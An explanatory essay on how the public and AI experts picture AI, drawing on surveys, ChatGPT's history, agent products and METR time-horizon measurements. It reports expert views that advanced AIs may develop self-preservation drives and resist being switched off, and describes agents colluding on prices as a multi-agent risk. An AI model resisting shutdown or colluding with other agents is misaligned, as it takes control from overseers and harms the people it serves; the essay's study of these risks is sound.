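In late 2024, the polling company Gallup and Telescope, a foundation that backs technology projects, surveyed 3,975 American adults. Thirty-six percent said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99 percent had used at least one of six common products that contain it (Gallup, 2025). The six included navigation apps, social media feeds and virtual assistants (Tech Brew, 2025). Gallup concluded that almost two thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

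That conclusion depends heavily on the questions asked. Brookings, an American research institution, compared Gallup's survey, which asked about products, with a Pew survey from only a few months earlier, which asked people for their impression of how often they interact with AI. In the Pew survey, 57 percent said they did so at least several times a week. Someone may also know that a navigation app calculates the fastest route but not call that AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that many Americans knew of common ways they might encounter AI, though fewer could identify all six uses in the survey.

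Pew's 2026 figures also suggest that people notice AI outside chatbots. Sixty-six percent of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, but only 34 percent use a chatbot that often. So about a third of adults must be counting something else as AI, perhaps the AI summaries in search results.

Navigation apps and feeds were also easy to overlook before ChatGPT. This helps explain why people don't picture them when they hear "AI", but it doesn't explain why they picture chatbots instead of robots.

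ChatGPT, by contrast, was very hard to mistake for ordinary software, because it often described itself as a language model. During training, OpenAI had people compare possible replies and choose the better ones. Jan Leike, who then led the team working to make OpenAI's models do what users want, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that a good reply was supposed to make clear that it came from an AI system. The raters ranked the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" highly, and the model used it so often that OpenAI (2022) listed the habit among ChatGPT's limitations at launch.

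### "The simplest way to ship"

The technology behind ChatGPT was not new. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through an application programming interface (API), which let software developers build OpenAI's models into their own programs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT performed about the same as the earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology".

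This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, because it comes close to an experiment. OpenAI offered much the same technology in two forms, and only the chatbot became famous. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on conversations, which the company's scientist Liam Fedus said helped a great deal. It made ChatGPT free, too, and released it without a waiting list. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast that both decisions mattered. The comparison therefore shows that how OpenAI packaged its technology made a big difference, but not how much of that difference came from the text box.

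OpenAI nearly released specialised products instead of a general chatbot. Turley described an internal hackathon where staff built several, including a coding tool and a bot that joined meetings, but when they tested these, people kept wanting to use them for something else. A Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025) said that OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on specialised products, then changed their minds in November because those products hadn't caught on inside the company. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), Schulman argued for keeping the product broad and releasing it early.

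A chat window suited a product meant to do almost anything, because people could type whatever they wanted. Turley gave a more practical reason, calling chat "the simplest way to ship at the time". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the choice sound more deliberate. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said in January 2023 that he had "very deeply believed" people wanted to interact with these models through dialogue, and that OpenAI had kept trying to persuade other developers to build a product like that.

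Altman was speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was easy to remember having been confident. His colleagues had expected much less. The Verge reported that in an internal poll, most of those who guessed thought ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, but it passed a million within five days. Turley's team had planned to learn what it could over the holidays and then wind the product down.

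If OpenAI had released the coding tool first, people might now think of AI as something that edits files. That is speculation, but the first famous product built on a language model didn't have to be a chatbot. Other companies then made the choice harder to reverse by copying it. Google released Bard, now called Gemini, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* quotes an article that says OpenAI "solidified the oracular chatbot" as the main way people interact with language models. Turley said he was "baffled" that so many companies had copied the format and said he hoped they would try something else.

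### Assistants and copilots

People can tell from ChatGPT's name that they are meant to chat with it. OpenAI had planned to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5" and shortened the name the night before the release. Turley said the team had been trying to sound as nerdy as possible, because it saw ChatGPT as a research demonstration and didn't expect a hit.

Other common names encourage people to picture AI as a tool more than as a chatbot. An assistant works for somebody, and a copilot sits beside a pilot who can take the controls. OpenAI used the idea of an assistant in training as well as in marketing. According to its launch post, trainers wrote example conversations in which they played both the user and "an AI assistant". Microsoft calls its chatbot Copilot, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 17 percent of American adults use it.

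These names probably affect how people see AI, as the companion video did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, though a name alone may have much less effect. Researchers could test this by giving people the same agent under the names "assistant", "copilot" and "agent", then asking what they expect it to do after they close the window.

OpenAI also designs its agents to seem controllable. Turley said the company lets people watch what ChatGPT is doing in agent mode, much as a screen in a Waymo driverless taxi shows passengers the surrounding cars. He didn't expect people to watch the whole time, but said the display "gives you a mental model and makes you feel in control". He said ChatGPT also asks people to confirm things, which gives them some actual control, whereas a display nobody watches only makes them feel in control. Such design choices can make an agent feel more familiar than it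 is, which adds to the misunderstanding OpenAI complains about.

### Turing's typed questions

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the usual modern version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked this method because the judge could ask about almost anything, while the machine's appearance and voice wouldn't count against it. In one sample exchange from his paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong, as a person's might be.

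The game became known as the Turing test, and it may have led people to treat conversation as the sign of an intelligent machine. If so, when a program could hold a convincing conversation about nearly any subject, they would have recognised it at once as the AI they had heard about. The 2019 survey partly fits this explanation. Americans recognised AI more readily in Siri than in Google Search, but they also recognised it in driverless cars, which people don't need to talk to.

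The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, since the test was more than 70 years old when ChatGPT came out. The people who built ChatGPT didn't expect conversation to impress anyone much. They told The Verge that they had seen chatbots as a minor, unremarkable part of their field, and OpenAI had demonstrated one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 to almost no attention. At most, the old idea prepared people to be impressed once a chatbot was good enough and easy to try.

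Turing used conversation to test for intelligence in general. A machine that could play chess and write a sonnet would have an advantage in his test because the judge might ask for either. The chatbot picture instead treats conversation as all that AI does. A person could accept the Turing test and still expect a machine that passed it to do much more than talk.

### Films, screenshots and headlines

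Turley blames films for some of the public's fear, saying that "decades of movies on AI" have "a certain mental model baked in". That model is something like HAL 9000, which talks to its spaceship's crew but also tries to kill them, rather than a chatbot. Only 8 percent of Americans thought first of robots and science fiction, so films probably aren't the main influence on what people picture.

News coverage is a more plausible cause. The Verge observed in 2024 that "ChatGPT" had become almost synonymous with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material). Tech Brew noted the following month that people often use "generative AI" interchangeably with "AI". If both are right, a reader could easily come to equate ChatGPT with the whole field. These are journalists' impressions, though, and neither outlet counted how often people use the terms this way.

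Even news stories about agents can call them chatbots. AFP's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent tool's creator* (2026) described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a place where "chatbots converse". News pictures may also reinforce the idea of AI as a chatbot. The Verge illustrated its history of ChatGPT with hands typing on a laptop in front of the ChatGPT logo. An agent at work offers little to photograph, and AFP's story used a photograph of OpenAI's logo near a computer motherboard.

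A few examples can't show what most readers see. Researchers would need to count the products and images in a large sample of articles over several years, then check whether changes in coverage came before changes in what people pictured. Without that check, they couldn't rule out that newspapers write about ChatGPT because their readers already use it.

People also saw chatbots on social media. Schulman told Heaven that in the days after ChatGPT's release, his Twitter feed filled up with screenshots of it. Turley said he still reads the comments under popular TikTok videos, where people swap ideas for using ChatGPT. A question and its answer fit in one image. An agent's four hours of work are much harder to share, and a screenshot of the final report would look like another chatbot reply. This may help explain how so many people came to know about chatbots without using them, but this explanation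 is hard to test after the fact.

### OpenClaw and the return of the chat window

In early 2026, an agent called OpenClaw briefly became the most talked-about product in AI. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had published it in November 2025 as a weekend project, called Clawdbot at the time. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, people could text it on WhatsApp or Telegram and have it manage their calendar, sort their email, run scripts and browse the web. Fortune (2026) described it as "always on", unlike models that "wait for a prompt".

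According to Willison (2026), more than 196,000 people had starred the project by 15 February on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star works much like a bookmark. *Agents Unleashed* reported millions of installations and said hobbyists had bought so many Mac Mini computers to run their agents around the clock that the machines sold out. OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month.

Pew began its survey two days after Willison's count, and under 0.5 percent of Americans thought first of agents. The excitement had evidently not yet changed what the general public pictured. Part of the reason is that OpenClaw had far fewer users than ChatGPT, which already had 700 million a week in August 2025, according to Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*. Even ten million OpenClaw installations would be less than 2 percent of that, and one enthusiast may have installed it several times. OpenClaw's first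 version was also hard to set up. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), explained that it suited enthusiasts because they could choose almost everything, but every choice gave newcomers another setting to understand.

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, was meant to make setup simpler. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) called it a major update, with changes ranging from installation to memory and security. 爱范儿 reported that the installer now looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription the user already has, and that the program opens directly into a conversation with the agent.

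As OpenClaw's developers tried to reach ordinary people, they made it look more like a chatbot. Many new users will probably see the familiar window and assume that the agent waits for their next message. But OpenClaw 2.0 also has a card that shows the progress of tasks still under way, so someone who comes back after lunch can see that the agent kept working while they were away, which a chatbot wouldn't do.

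ChatGPT is changing in a similar way. In December 2024 Turley told The Verge that chat was "not what we meant to build" and that he would be "very surprised" if ChatGPT still looked like a chatbot a year later. He also said OpenAI would move as gradually as possible in giving ChatGPT the ability to act, because "the last thing I want is a big bang release". Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026), a summary of a later podcast with Turley, says OpenAI is rebuilding ChatGPT to work for people without waiting for their questions.

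Releasing these abilities slowly gives OpenAI time to find problems, but it may also keep users from noticing when their chatbot becomes something else. Users may not use the new abilities either. Turley thinks delegating to AI is "quite unnatural" for most people because they don't normally look for tasks to hand over.

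## How AI experts picture AI

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 98 percent of the experts said they had used a chatbot, about three times the share among the public. Many of them also know how the model behind it works. Their picture of AI can be a standard for judging other people's answers to questions about today's technology, as it was when the Searchlight poll asked how a chatbot produces a reply. But experts disagree about larger questions, such as whether people will stay in control of AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that they have reached no consensus on how likely people are to lose control.

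### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, which is the most direct evidence on how experts picture AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published research or worked in machine learning for at least a year, and about 10 percent replied. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

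To write the survey, Field went through 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, used Claude to pick out their main objections to worrying about AI, and turned these into nine statements. Participants rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

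| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
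| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

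37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools. The average score was 3.06, almost exactly the midpoint, so about as many probably disagreed, with the rest undecided. Even the safety researchers were fairly close to the middle on this statement, though they were much surer that an off switch won't always work.

Respondents who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". In the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents expected AIs to develop drives of their own and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

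The clusters are patterns in the answers, and Field doesn't count how many experts fit each one. Many experts hold parts of both. Seventy-seven percent said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent said people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since someone can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want colleagues to work on it.

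Experts' beliefs about control also varied with how soon they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who trust the switch may see less reason to wait, or eagerness for AGI may make it easier to trust the switch.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Many of the experts barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence," an idea Bengio and colleagues rely on, means that almost any goal gives an AI reason to do things like stay switched on. Sixty-three percent of Field's participants had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which makes the experts sound less informed than they were.

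Experts who knew terms such as "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people, tended to worry more. Of those familiar with that term, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they reject it.

But worry could also come first, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who find the fear silly. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the experts expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, though far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence". The link between knowing that term and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the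 other.

The sample also included very few safety researchers, about ten people or 9.3 percent. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the fellowship, so they had probably learned the vocabulary because they had already decided to work on the problem. Their average rating of the statement about the off switch is so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to roughly 21 percent, which would explain some of the gap but not most of it.

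Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test causes. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for expertise.

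The low response rate is another problem, since people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The survey also came out in 2025, before its participants had seen what the agents of 2026 can do, so some of the 42 percent who thought AGI was too far away to worry about might answer differently now.

### LeCun, Yampolskiy and the second chance

Field's survey shows which beliefs go together, but not how people argue for them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026. It uses language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then pairs optimists with pessimists to find the claims at the root of each disagreement.

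One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. By Field's account, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which gives engineers time to fix problems as they appear. If someone builds an AI to manipulate people, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks it like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence under control forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the developers would need software that had no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as the system rewrote itself, because a single failure could be final.

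As Koçak and colleagues point out, the two don't clash over values, because both consider extinction unacceptable. Both also largely agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

LeCun's optimism doesn't depend on picturing AI as a chatbot. The assistants he describes would deal with other AI systems on people's behalf, and a spam filter is useful because nobody has to approve each decision. An expert can evidently expect AI to do a lot by itself while people stay in control.

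Koçak and colleagues found similar disagreements in 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. Claims about present facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements. Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 percent of those disagreements, and forecasts for 26 percent. Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as "design versus emergence". Some optimists argue that AI won't have dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution gave animals theirs. Pessimists think AI's abilities and failures can go beyond what its makers foresee.

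Podcast guests may not represent expert opinion well, since the host picks them and some aren't AI researchers. The language models' analysis may also be wrong about some arguments. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked, which suggests the summaries are mostly reliable, but identifying where two arguments diverge is harder than summarising them. If the main finding is right, more knowledge of how today's models work won't settle who is right about control, because LeCun and Yampolskiy already have that knowledge.

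### What the public expects and experts don't

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experts expect more of everything from AI than the public does. It surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The scores below run from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen") and are not probabilities.

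| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| helps me with my tasks | +87 | +39 |
| drives cars independently | +60 | +69 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |
| is beyond human control | −24 | +18 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

Across all 71 statements, experts gave higher likelihood scores than the public, averaging 25 against 13. They also saw less risk and more benefit. But they thought it much less likely than the public did that people would lose control of AI, even though they were more confident that it would make independent decisions, so they evidently didn't equate the two.

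Part of the difference may come from people guessing. If many people had no firm opinion, the public's average would be closer to zero on every statement, which could explain why the public seems less sure that AI will help them and that it won't destroy humanity. Guessing can't explain the answers about control, where the public's average is on the opposite side of zero from the experts'.

Each person saw only some of the statements, so each expert average is based on about 25 people. The nine-point gap for driving could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 42-point gap for control is much less likely to be. The experts were also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and 78 percent were men. According to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), the data come from early 2023, just after ChatGPT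 came out.

Petrova also describes an exploratory analysis that sorted the statements into two groups by how people rated them: those about supportive systems, such as health monitors, and those about systems that act with authority, for example by making political decisions or directing a war. Both experts and the public made this distinction, but the public more readily saw the second group as a severe threat. This distinction resembles Field's division between tool and agent, except that one person can expect both kinds of system to exist.

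*When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes a larger, newer comparison by Pew, which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Forty-seven percent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11 percent of the public. Experts worried much less than the public about job losses (25 percent against 56 percent), but just as much about bias and people getting false information from AI.

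AI experts may look more enthusiastic than the public partly because so many of them are men, and men are more excited about AI than women in both groups. But sex can't be the whole explanation, because 30 percent of female experts were more excited than concerned, twice the share of men in the public.

Experts' trust in AI companies also seems to depend on where they work. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Pew Research Center didn't ask whether experts at companies were more confident because they know more about their employers' precautions or because they have more reason to defend their employers.

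### Whether a judge needs feelings

Experts and the public can also make nearly the same forecast while having different ideas about how a mind relates to its abilities. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI might have subjective experience, such as seeing something or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| Chance that AI has subjective experience | Researchers (median) | Public (median) |
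|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts, but people within each group disagreed widely. For 2100, the middle half of researchers' answers ranged from 30 to 95 percent, and the middle half of the public's ranged from 24 to 95 percent. So you can't tell much about someone's forecast from knowing that they are an AI researcher. Only about 6 percent of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, so interest in that subject is unlikely to be why they took part.

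The public and the researchers differed more on whether an AI would need subjective experience to do certain jobs. Most of the public thought it would need this to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability in the survey that most researchers thought required subjective experience. Lin warns about this link between skill and feeling, and people who make it may be surprised by an AI that judges well without feeling anything.

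The public and researchers made similar forecasts, but they also differed on policy. Forty-one percent of the public said developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 percent of researchers. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, while researchers were about evenly split. Dreksler and colleagues couldn't tell whether people wanted these rules to protect humans or to protect the AI.

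A smaller survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found a similar gap over creativity. It compared 76 people who research or build AI with 212 who don't, recruited mainly through email lists and social media. Seventy-four percent of the non-practitioners strongly believed that AI can't be creative, compared with 32 percent of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any original combination of ideas as creative, while other people expect an intention behind it. If so, the two groups could agree about how good an AI-written poem is and still disagree about whether the AI was creative.

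### The same disagreement or different pictures

Some of the gap between experts and the public comes from what each group counts as AI. Seventy-nine percent of the experts Pew surveyed thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of Americans said they did. The experts were probably counting social media feeds and other products that many people don't call AI.

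Experts can talk past one another in the same way. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant answered that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that people assume the warnings are only about language models. Both could be right, because the first was describing the AI of the day and the second was thinking about systems that don't exist yet.

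Koçak and colleagues' method can separate real contradictions from cases like this, at least among podcast guests. Optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 26 percent of those about what AI will do to human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that talking to AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this but thought real human contact was better, so more data on loneliness wouldn't bring them much closer.

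Experts may also be thinking of different people's lives than the public is when they judge AI. Seventy-six percent of the experts Pew surveyed thought AI was more likely to help than harm them personally, against 24 percent of the public. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that experts understand AI better, since many of them earn a living from it. Second Raven found a similar split among ordinary Americans, depending on whether they were thinking about individuals or society.

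On self-driving cars, experts and the public come closer to disagreeing about the same thing, since nearly everyone can picture one. Fifty-one percent of Pew's experts thought AI would do better than people who drive for a living, compared with 19 percent of the public. The Germans in Brauner and colleagues' study were at least as confident as the experts that AI would drive cars within ten years, but they rated the risk far higher, at +36 against −11. They could imagine a car driving itself but doubted that it would be safe, which can be checked against crash records.

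## How far advanced systems differ from a chatbot

The table compares the chatbot picture of AI with the most capable systems of late 2026. It is much easier to check how well the picture fits these systems than whether people will stay in control of AI, which nobody can check yet.

| | In the chatbot picture | Leading systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long it works unasked | Until it finishes a reply | Until it finishes a task, which might take a skilled person a day or more |
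| What it can change | The text on the screen | Whatever it can reach through its tools, such as code, files and websites |
| How many work together | One | One, or a whole team |
| Who can see it | The person who asked | Sometimes only the company that owns it, and sometimes nobody until later |
| What its failures look like | A wrong answer | An unwanted action, which may affect somebody who never used the system |

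A system can fit the chatbot picture in one respect but not another. For example, an agent on a programmer's laptop may work for hours, unlike a chatbot, but the programmer is the only person it affects and can see what it is doing.

### Time horizons

How long an agent can usefully work is hard to measure, because one that runs all night may have got stuck in the first ten minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method.

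1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. The model gets six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half, because t/h is then 1.

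An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes about half the time. People often mistake it for how long the AI can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

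In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days. They also found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would become 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling roughly every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

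The one-hour and 27-hour figures rest on different tasks, so they don't show that AI became 27 times as capable in 20 months. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its older set, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Human times for the newest set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

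The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

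Equal proportional increases in task length also don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

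Agents' time horizons look much shorter in everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its researchers' agents finish a task without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

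If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, these agents would finish half of the tasks that take a person roughly two hours. That length is less than a tenth of METR's figure. The figures differ partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a task from a colleague often depends on things nobody wrote down. OpenAI's method may also understate the agents' ability, because a researcher may step in to help only out of impatience.

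A system that finishes even two hours of skilled work from one request is already doing far more than answering a question. Whether the right figure is two hours or 27 therefore matters less here, though it matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will do most research by itself.

### What agents can change

What an agent can change depends on its access, so the same model might be able to edit a single spreadsheet at one company and run the servers at another.

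Inside AI companies, agents work on the code that produces later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and as a result write more code and run more experiments. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

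The agents are much better at some of this work than at the rest. OpenAI estimated, according to EconoTimes, that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring doesn't affect a training run unless the agent can also stop the run, whereas a mistake in the code that runs a finished model could affect everyone who uses that model, including people who only chat with it.

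### Teams of agents

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s about how often each kind of class group turns up. A class group describes how far a number system departs from having a single factorisation for every number. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 splits into primes only as 2 × 3. If the number system also includes the square root of −5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further.

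According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026), a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof, and computers checked the main theorems. Pagano's role was closer to supervising a research group than to asking a chatbot for help. The result shows that a team of agents can do original research, but not whether a single agent could have done the same.

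Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that AI researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Someone reading and answering each message in a chat window could hardly use that much computing.

Several agents together can go wrong even if each one works as intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide these failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

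- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way. Two agents that look after the same website might each keep undoing the other's repairs.
- In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. Agents that buy supplies for rival hospitals might bid up the price until both hospitals lose.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when people would rather they competed. Pricing agents at two shops might learn that both earn more if neither undercuts the other.

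Testing one agent at a time could miss all of these problems. A pricing agent that behaves well alone may settle on high prices only when it meets a similar agent. Hammond and colleagues also warn about network effects, in which a small change to a few agents spreads and greatly changes how the whole group behaves. But many of these problems already occur among people and simple programs, so regulators and engineers have some experience with them. Competition authorities, for example, dealt with price fixing long before AI agents existed.

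Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first appear across a group of agents, none of which has general ability by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one very capable system. In a patchwork, one agent might be good at searching the scientific literature, another at statistics and a third at writing software, while a fourth decides which of them to use. Somebody who tested each agent separately might find nothing remarkable.

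The proposed remedy is to have agents deal with one another in controlled markets, with transaction rules, auditable records and reputations that agents can lose. That would help only if the important agents took part, and a company that builds a team of agents for its own use might see no reason to put it in a market. Patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis. Adding agents can create confusion as easily as it adds ability, because one agent can build on another's mistake. DeepMind's team of agents isn't a clear example of a patchwork, since its members used a version of one model, Gemini 4. It is closer to Amodei's image of many copies of one powerful system working together.

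### Behind company doors

The version of Gemini 4 that DeepMind's agents used was internal, so the public couldn't have tried it. Anthropic also used an unreleased model for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). 3-SAT is a logic problem similar to a puzzle with switches. Each condition in the puzzle gives a required position for up to three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its required position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

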